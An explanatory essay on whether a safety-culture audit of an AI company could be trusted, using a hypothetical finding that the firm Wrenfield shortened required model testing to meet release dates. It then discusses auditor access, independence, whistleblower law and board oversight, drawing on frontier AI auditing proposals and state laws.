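> **Finding 1 (high priority): Wrenfield cut required safety testing to keep release dates.** **Criteria:** The safety framework gives evaluation teams at least 20 business days with each model. They must finish all required evaluations before the release committee decides, unless the head of safety has already signed a waiver. **Condition:** On six of ten releases, teams had between 11 and 19 days. When the committee decided, 14 of 120 required evaluations were unfinished. Five of these, on Releases 2, 7 and 8, had no valid waiver. **Cause:** When models left training late, Wrenfield usually kept the release date and shortened testing. Shorter testing absorbed 41 of the 49 days of delay. Three managers did not forward four of six written requests for more time, and no rule required them to. The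 bonus plan rewards launching on time, and Wrenfield made no deductions for the breaches. **Effect:** The committee made decisions without information that the framework requires. Customers used Release 7 for 16 days without safeguards that its capabilities called for. **Recommendations:** (1) If a model leaves training late, its release date should move back by the same number of days unless the committee records a reason. (2) Evaluators should send requests for more time directly to the committee, with a copy to the board's audit committee. (3) The board should recalculate the safety part of last year's bonuses. Internal audit will test all three changes on the next four releases.

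The overall conclusion is narrower than "Wrenfield has a bad safety culture", and the auditors state what they could not establish.

> Internal audit concludes that, in the past year, Wrenfield's controls did not reliably prevent release dates from reducing the time for required safety testing. Managers in the release process repeatedly treated those dates as fixed, although the committee had the power to move them. The evidence does not establish that rivals' launches caused the loss of testing time, or that employees who asked for delays suffered for it. Internal audit gives no opinion on the safety of any model or on the culture of the company as a whole.

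## Whether a culture audit of an AI company could be believed

Wrenfield's auditors had complete test logs, staff who talked, and an audit committee that wanted an answer. A real AI company might offer less. Before relying on a culture audit of one, a reader has to accept six premises:

1. The auditors got the records and people they needed.
2. They judged the company against agreed criteria.
3. Staff spoke candidly.
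4. The auditors understood the technical work well enough to see when someone had cut a test short.
5. What they found in a quiet period also holds when a release is near.
6. The board can act on a bad result.

A critical report can be believed even if some of these assumptions are false. Wrenfield's logs and waivers would prove that it skipped required tests even if every interviewee had lied. A favorable report is harder to trust because it depends on nobody having hidden a file, kept quiet or fooled the auditors.

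### Access to records and people

Internal auditors have a better claim to a company's records than most outsiders do, but Anthropic is giving outside evaluators more access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them permanent access to its safety practices, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). The next month the company began giving METR "employee-like access", and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026).

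According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, and can speak directly to employees. A culture auditor would need little more access. But the work Anthropic lists for Accenture, a consultancy, is technical: attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see.

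Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors primarily need access to people. He is quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* as arguing that auditors with a million documents get as little done as auditors with none.

A company can also refuse an auditor's request. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company does so without adequate justification. Refusing then has a downside for the company, provided that the auditors report it.

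### Culture in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts use non-public information to verify AI companies' safety and security claims. Several of the more than 40 contributors work for METR or Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

The proposal has auditors examine the whole company, including its models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, which covers safety and security culture. Knowing what incentives a document's writer faced helps an auditor judge how far to trust it. Interviews that reveal a habit of cutting corners may also point to missing safeguards. At the end of 2025, outside assessments of AI companies rarely covered culture.

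The proposal has four levels of assurance. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Added access to the organization | Work that bears on culture | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Written statements, organization chart, key staff | Interviews about governance and reporting lines | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Decision records, safety documents, past incidents, staff in several functions | Comparing how people make decisions with the written policy | $1 million or more |
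| 3. High | Several years | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Reviewing major decisions as they happen, and assessing safety culture across functions | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently selected teams, with inspections at short notice | Teams verify the company separately, and whistleblowers can earn bounties | Several million dollars a year |

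Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level for frontier AI in general and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Only the high level includes an assessment of safety culture, and in January 2026 they considered that level very difficult to achieve. But much of the Wrenfield engagement would fit the moderate level, since the auditors mostly compared records and interviews with the company's rules. Auditors at that level would not have access to internal messages, so they might miss the request for more time that a manager never forwarded, unless an evaluator mentioned it.

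The cost of a culture audit is not the obstacle for Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Criteria that the company can rewrite

With no agreed standard, Wrenfield's auditors relied on the company's own safety framework. A skeptic can point out that the company wrote that framework and may loosen it before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to define their own criteria.

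Auditors can at least test each release against the version of the framework in force when testing began, and list every later change. That is enough to conclude whether the company kept its commitments. Judging whether those commitments were adequate requires an outside standard.

### Candor, shares and confidentiality

Employees of AI companies often own shares, so speaking candidly to an auditor can cost them money. Suppose an evaluator holds $2 million in stock and tells an auditor something that delays a launch. If the share price falls by 3%, the evaluator loses $60,000, and colleagues with similar holdings lose about as much.

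Asking about events that left records helps, but auditors also need people to tell them about requests that nobody wrote down. Auditors' own pay also affects whether outsiders believe them. Anthropic says independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and an internal auditor paid partly in company shares does not meet that standard. An AI company that wants outsiders to believe its internal auditors should pay them in cash and bar them from owning its stock.

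Confidentiality agreements can also keep staff from speaking freely to outside auditors. OpenAI's clauses, for instance, exempt reports made internally or to regulators, but not those made to an outside audit firm. Before the auditors interview anyone, the company should release its staff in writing from any duty to keep information from them.

The law offers limited help. *California SB 53* (2025) has special protections for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's rules for AI developers, or retaliate against them for doing so.

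But these protections apply only when employees report to certain people: the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Outside auditors are not on the list, and an internal auditor is on it only if assessing these risks is part of the job. A company could easily write that into the job description.

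Protection also depends on what the evaluator reports. The law penalizes large developers that break their own frameworks, so an evaluator who reported Wrenfield's missing tests to the attorney general would probably be protected. An evaluator who reported only that managers treat release dates as fixed might not be protected under these provisions, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

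SB 53 does address one problem that Boeing's certifiers faced, the difficulty of proving retaliation. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. Auditors can compare those reports with what they hear in interviews. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law's protections in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits the law with recognizing that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

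### Recognizing a shortened test

A log can record a test as complete when it was not. Suppose the test plan calls for 100 attempts at a hacking task because the model succeeds only occasionally. With the launch approaching, an evaluator stops after 10 attempts and marks the test finished. If the model succeeds in 2% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 87% with 100 attempts but only 18% with 10. The log would probably show a finished test with no successes, which would look reassuring.

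An auditor without technical training might count this test as done, but an engineer who has run such tests would check the number of attempts or compare the computing time used with the amount planned. At the moderate level of assurance, auditors also repeat a sample of the company's own tests.

Chiodo argues that the audit team needs a counterpart for every role in development. That may be right for an audit of whether a model is safe. A culture audit needs fewer specialists because its auditors only have to check whether people ran the tests they had promised.

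Finding even a few independent auditors can be difficult, since many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning such shares and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would also let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks on audits led by someone else.

### Releases and the audit calendar

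Audit functions usually plan a year at a time, but AI companies release models much more often. Mowshowitz names four Anthropic models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable) in explaining why the company's growth slowed in a single quarter. Wrenfield releases a model about every five weeks. If its auditors need three months to finish and report, the company will release two or three more models in that time.

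Brundage and colleagues class safety culture as a slow-moving part of a company that needs a deep review only once or twice a year. Shared beliefs may well change that slowly, but the behavior they produce can change in weeks, as it did during Wells Fargo's January sales campaigns. An auditor who visited in a quiet month would have seen the bank's best behavior.

Auditors can split the work by interviewing staff and analyzing pay once a year, then spending a few days at every release checking test dates, waivers and requests for more time. Brundage and colleagues also want assurance to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. For a culture audit, a new bonus plan, a looser safety framework or a stock market listing would be good reasons to treat the last opinion as out of date.

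### A board that can act

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators inside AI companies may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Internal auditors face the same risk, and staff who expect an audit to change nothing have less reason to talk to the auditors.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public, describes who holds power there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. The seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it.

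If an audit found that the founders rush releases, the finding would therefore go to a board that a founder chairs. The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 1.4% of the company, or $14 billion if the company is worth $1 trillion, though each has pledged to give away 80%.

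The structure has advantages too. Most companies have no body above the board for internal auditors to report to, but Anthropic could give its head of internal audit the right to report directly to the trustees. Ordinary shareholders also can't vote out directors for delaying a profitable model.

The trust's power in a conflict is uncertain. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. More generally, current and former OpenAI employees doubted in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, excerpted by the California State Assembly, that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the financial incentives to avoid oversight.

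Amodei (2026), the chief executive of an AI company, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. A board could impose such a requirement by deciding in advance which audit findings will stop a release. Auditors could then report whether the board kept to that decision.

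### Who should do the work

| | Access | Independence | Technical skill | If the board ignores the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house auditors | Daily, at every release | The company pays them, perhaps in shares | Often limited | They can report it again |
| In-house auditors with outside psychologists and engineers | The same, plus interviewers with no career at the company | The company still chooses and pays everyone | Good, if the engineers have run such tests | The same |
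| Independent audit firm | Whatever the contract allows | No shares, but it wants next year's contract | Good, but experts are scarce | It can publish, if the contract allows |
| Government supervisor | Whatever the law allows it to demand | No contract to lose | It competes with AI companies for engineers | It may be able to fine the company or order changes |

Brundage and colleagues consider in-house auditors, on their own, too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance. That is a fair judgment about assurance for outsiders, but for a board's own information, in-house auditors with outside help are probably the best choice available now. The in-house auditors can follow each release, and an evaluator may tell a visiting psychologist things they would not tell a colleague.

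Independent firms have their own weaknesses. Chiodo fears that evaluators who have a badge and a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will make friends there and find it hard to criticize them. In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture." Both objections apply even more strongly to internal auditors, who may have worked at the company for years. Independent firms also depend on their clients' fees. In other industries, a common warning threshold is when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm whose only clients were six frontier AI companies paying equal fees would get about 17% from each.

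A supervisor like the Dutch central bank would be best placed to deal with an unwilling board, and the EU's AI Office is the nearest equivalent. But supervisors may be tempted to rely on the company's own auditors. Risk managers in American banking have warned that this could compromise independence (Xiao, 2026, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*).

Outsiders would find a combination of internal and independent auditing more convincing than either alone. An independent firm could recalculate the lost testing days from the original logs, interview some of the evaluators again, and publish whether it reached the same result as the internal auditors.

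### What Illinois will require

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly. California and New York both dropped the audit requirement before enacting their laws (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

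The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not mention culture. Its mandatory audit covers the section on safety frameworks, under which companies must publish a framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new model. The whistleblower protections are in a different section, so the audit does not have to cover them.

An audit could still cover parts of culture indirectly. Auditors must assess internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", so they could reasonably ask whether the head of safety has ever stopped a release. They must also explain any material deviation from the requirements and the reason for it. At Wrenfield, they would have to report the missing tests, and a thorough auditor would find the managers who held back requests. But if Wrenfield's framework had set no minimum testing time,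 an 11-day test would not count as a deviation.

The law forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. However, companies may restrict note-taking and copying, which would make it harder for a second auditor to check the work. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

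### False comfort, or management's word

A clean opinion from a culture audit could make a board relax when it should not. Favorable assessments preceded the accidents on Snorre A and Deepwater Horizon. But without an audit, a board has only management's account and its own opinion of itself, and the Commonwealth Bank board's opinion of itself was too favorable.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be right. Suppose 30 of 100 AI companies cut required tests before launches. An audit catches 18 of them and misses 12. Of the other 70, it wrongly flags seven and clears 63. That leaves 75 companies with a clean report, of which 12 (16%) are cutting tests. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a company is cutting tests from 30% to 16%, which is useful, but a board that treats 16% as zero may cancel the checks that would have revealed the problem. A board that refuses an audit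 is still left with a 30% chance and doesn't know which group its company is in.

A clean opinion that stays private can mislead only the people inside the company who read it. If the company publishes it, customers and investors may rely on it too, but employees who know it is wrong can object, if they are protected from retaliation. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing never audited its culture or received a damning report and kept it private. If several competitors published their audits, outsiders would start to suspect a company that didn't.

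Publication may also make staff more guarded and give a listed company's lawyers a reason to ask for gentler wording. A reasonable compromise is to give the board the full report and publish a shorter statement that lists the criteria, the releases examined, any refusals of access, and the findings still open.

Someone must also decide what to redact. Amodei has said that Anthropic may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from its evaluators' reports, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". A company might have its lawyers commission a culture audit and then argue that the whole report is privileged. Illinois will require companies to describe and justify their redactions as far as confidentiality permits, so readers should at least learn what kind of information is missing.
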